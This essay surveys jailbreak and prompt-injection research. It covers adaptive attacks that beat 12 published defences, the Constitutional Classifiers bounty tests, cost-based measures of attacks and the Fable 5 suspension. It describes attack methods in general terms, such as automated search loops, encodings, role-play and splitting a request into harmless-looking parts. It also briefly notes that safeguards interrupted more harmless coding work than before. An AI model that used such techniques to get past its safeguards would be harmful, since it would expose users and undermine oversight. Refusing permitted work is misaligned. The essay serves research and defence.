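These percentages are for school arithmetic and don't carry over directly to dangerous tasks such as building a weapon, but they are enough to undermine a ranking based on success rates. Suppose an old attack gets answers to 60% of requests and 90% of those answers are correct, while a new attack gets answers to 65% of requests and 70% of those are correct. The old attack then yields a correct answer to 54% of requests, and the new one to about 46%. A paper comparing success rates would report a five-point gain for the new attack, even though it is less useful to the attacker.

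### When machines can do the incremental work

AI agents built by Fang and colleagues turned 30 published attacks into working code in about 28 minutes each, with success rates close to the originals on average. A paper that mainly re-implements and compares old attacks therefore saves other researchers much less work than it used to. In *Claudini* (2026), agents outperformed more than 30 existing search-based attacks, mostly by recombining and tuning them, so agents left running overnight can now do the same kind of work as a researcher who offers only another recombination.

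Automation weakens the case for publishing small improvements to attacks one at a time, but it makes those improvements easier to use. An evaluator could have agents tune an attack against each new defence without writing a paper about the attack. The agents would still need a sound way to score success, or they would only get better at fooling the judge.

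## Whether defences are getting stronger

The third objection in the final version of Rando's post, on ICLR Blogposts, is that models are harder to jailbreak than they were in 2023, so the research may already be helping. Rando agrees that systems have become more robust in practice, but he thinks most of the gain comes from companies now building their products as closed systems with many components. He writes that these protect users, but that worst-case robustness remains unsolved and people have broken every system in some way.

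Defences can block more jailbreaks without improving the worst case. Suppose a developer used to block 900 of every 1,000 known jailbreaks and now blocks 999. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum will almost always fail, which is a large improvement. But if the remaining jailbreak works for every dangerous request, anyone who knows it can still bypass the safeguards completely.

### Why Rando and his co-authors doubt the progress

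Rando refers readers to the longer paper he wrote with Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, which first appeared in February 2025. The four argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They cite vague definitions of harm, weak automated attacks and unreliable judges, and compare the situation with earlier work on image classifiers.

The limit on pixel changes gave that earlier work a minimum standard. A classifier that fails when someone makes tiny changes to a picture isn't robust, though one that passes may not be robust either. For some defences, researchers could prove that no change within the limit would alter the label. Rando and colleagues point out that this simplified problem is still largely unsolved after a decade.

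Jailbreak research does not limit how an attack may change the prompt, and it would be hard to choose a limit. An attack on an image classifier is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing, since the classifier should change its answer when a cat is replaced with a dog. But working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so there is no obvious reason to restrict the prompt.

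The paper describes similar problems in five other areas of research. One is building open models that stay safe even if someone retrains them. The attacker can then change the model as well as the prompt, so an evaluator has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions. Another is unlearning, which began as the task of removing the influence of a single training example, a problem with exact solutions. Now researchers want to remove everything a model knows about bioweapons while keeping its knowledge of biology, and nobody can define the boundary between the two exactly.

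Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to stop than attacks on images. An image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never mistake a cat for it, whereas a chat model should simply never explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes that rule hard to define and test. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes for a guarantee, but a less convincing argument against practical progress, because choosing the right questions and assembling the answers takes more skill than asking directly.

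The difficulty of measuring robustness also limits what the four can conclude, because without reliable measurements nobody can show that it has stood still. Their 2026 title says the field is not making any progress, but they are more careful in the text, where they allow that newer models may generally be harder to attack and say that worst-case robustness has "barely improved".

### What happened to Circuit Breakers

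Circuit Breakers, Rando's example of a defence worth breaking, looked promising in 2024, when it gave some protection even against his jailbreak images. But there was already reason to doubt it, because newer attacks had got past similar methods for detecting adversarial images. Rando and colleagues also cite 2024 tests in which human attackers found worst-case jailbreaks that automated methods missed, as part of the evidence that defences of this type can't reliably prevent unwanted behaviour.

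In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported an attack that beat Circuit Breakers on 100% of test requests. This is a much more direct test of Carlini and Tramèr's earlier argument, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both were among the 14 researchers involved.

The team chose 12 recent defences. Developers had mostly tested these on fixed lists of old attacks, or on standard automated attacks with small computing budgets, neither of which was designed to beat the particular defence. For each defence, the team picked the method of its own that seemed most likely to work and adapted it after failed attempts. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to propose more. In one version, the team trained a language model on the scores so that it wrote better attacks over time. In another, a language model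 varied the most successful candidates. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
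| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by the automated judge can't explain the difference. Keeping MELON's design secret would not have stopped most attacks, since an attacker who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

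On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. This compares one algorithm with a large crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical contestant was better than the algorithm.

The team tested only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the others against prompt injection. The paper is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers evaluate defences than about jailbreaks in particular. The attackers also had advantages that a member of the public would lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence that an input was malicious. They had plenty of computing power because the team wanted to know whether each defence would fail, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break.

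### A defence that held for thousands of hours

Anthropic's strongest defence was not among the 12. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that tries to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. They reason that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, and that the answers would have to be detailed and reliable because the novice couldn't check them. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would therefore be of little use.

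The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses it to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

In the first large test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. According to Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, nobody succeeded on more than six questions.

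That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A cheaper version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025. The system held for five days. By the end, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on attempts, and four of them had got answers to all eight questions, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The attackers had two advantages over a real criminal. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

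The most successful methods included encodings and role-play, the two families of attack that Rando tells researchers to stop extending. Anyone testing a new defence still has to try these old methods thoroughly. That doesn't make another role-play paper worthwhile, but Rando would presumably welcome an attack on a system that its makers present as robust.

#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes weaknesses that Anthropic found through further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer missed the meaning. These tricks made the model less useful, another case of the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The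 difference between the two worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

The new system evaluates each answer together with the request that produced it. A check on the model's internal activations, which uses very little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests in a month-long trial, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to computing requirements.

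Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts in tests of the previous generation, and four of those were universal.

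The improvement is less certain than it looks. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them universal. If the new system were no better than the old one, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. The fall in cost and refusals is large and much easier to measure.

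Volunteers may also miss things that specialists find. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, presented an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the strongest safeguards that companies had deployed. They recommend that defenders monitor patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. An automated search usually fails many times before it succeeds, so the failed requests may reveal it even when the final attack looks harmless.

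### The cost of an attack

The worst case, which Rando emphasises, may be the wrong target for a company protecting a product. Most people who would misuse a chatbot have limited skill and patience, so a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop nearly all of them. By that measure, defences have improved a great deal.

The best figures come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk published in December 2025 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Davies reports that the UK institute could still jailbreak every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Models' scores on standard capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Davies concludes that the gains came from companies investing in safeguards, and that models don't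 become secure just by getting smarter.

Those gains were uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with open weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. This fits Rando's explanation well, because open models lack the outer layers of a closed product. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't watch for attacks or fix the copy afterwards.

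Time is also a better measure of how hard it is to find a jailbreak than of how hard it is to use one. If an expert spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the public only if the developer notices the attack and blocks it before it spreads. Anthropic's stated strategy for its 2026 model Fable 5 takes this into account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and other jailbreaks narrow, and to detect and shut down the attacks that get through. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

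Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences protect users, but object that such systems are hard for outsiders to study. They warn that keeping researchers out has led to serious security failures in other fields. Sharma and colleagues leave some details of their classifiers out of the paper for security reasons, but Anthropic has let hundreds of outsiders attack the classifiers, offered prizes to those who succeeded, and published the results. This is considerably more open than Rando's description of closed systems suggests. A harder objection to answer is that the stakes rise as models become more capable. A determined group that needs to succeed only once can spend seven hours on an attack, even if that would deter a casual attacker.

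A useful measure would therefore have to include more than time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people can get it. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An attack success rate measures part of the second item and almost none of the others.

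The first item became a matter of government policy in June 2026. The dispute also shows why Rando wants test requests to break the developer's rules. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same and that this was routine defensive work. Its filter deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so getting past it doesn't necessarily mean getting anything dangerous. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the security expert Katie Moussouris also described the episode as "the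 model working as intended", in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned the next day, with safeguards that interrupted more harmless coding work than before.
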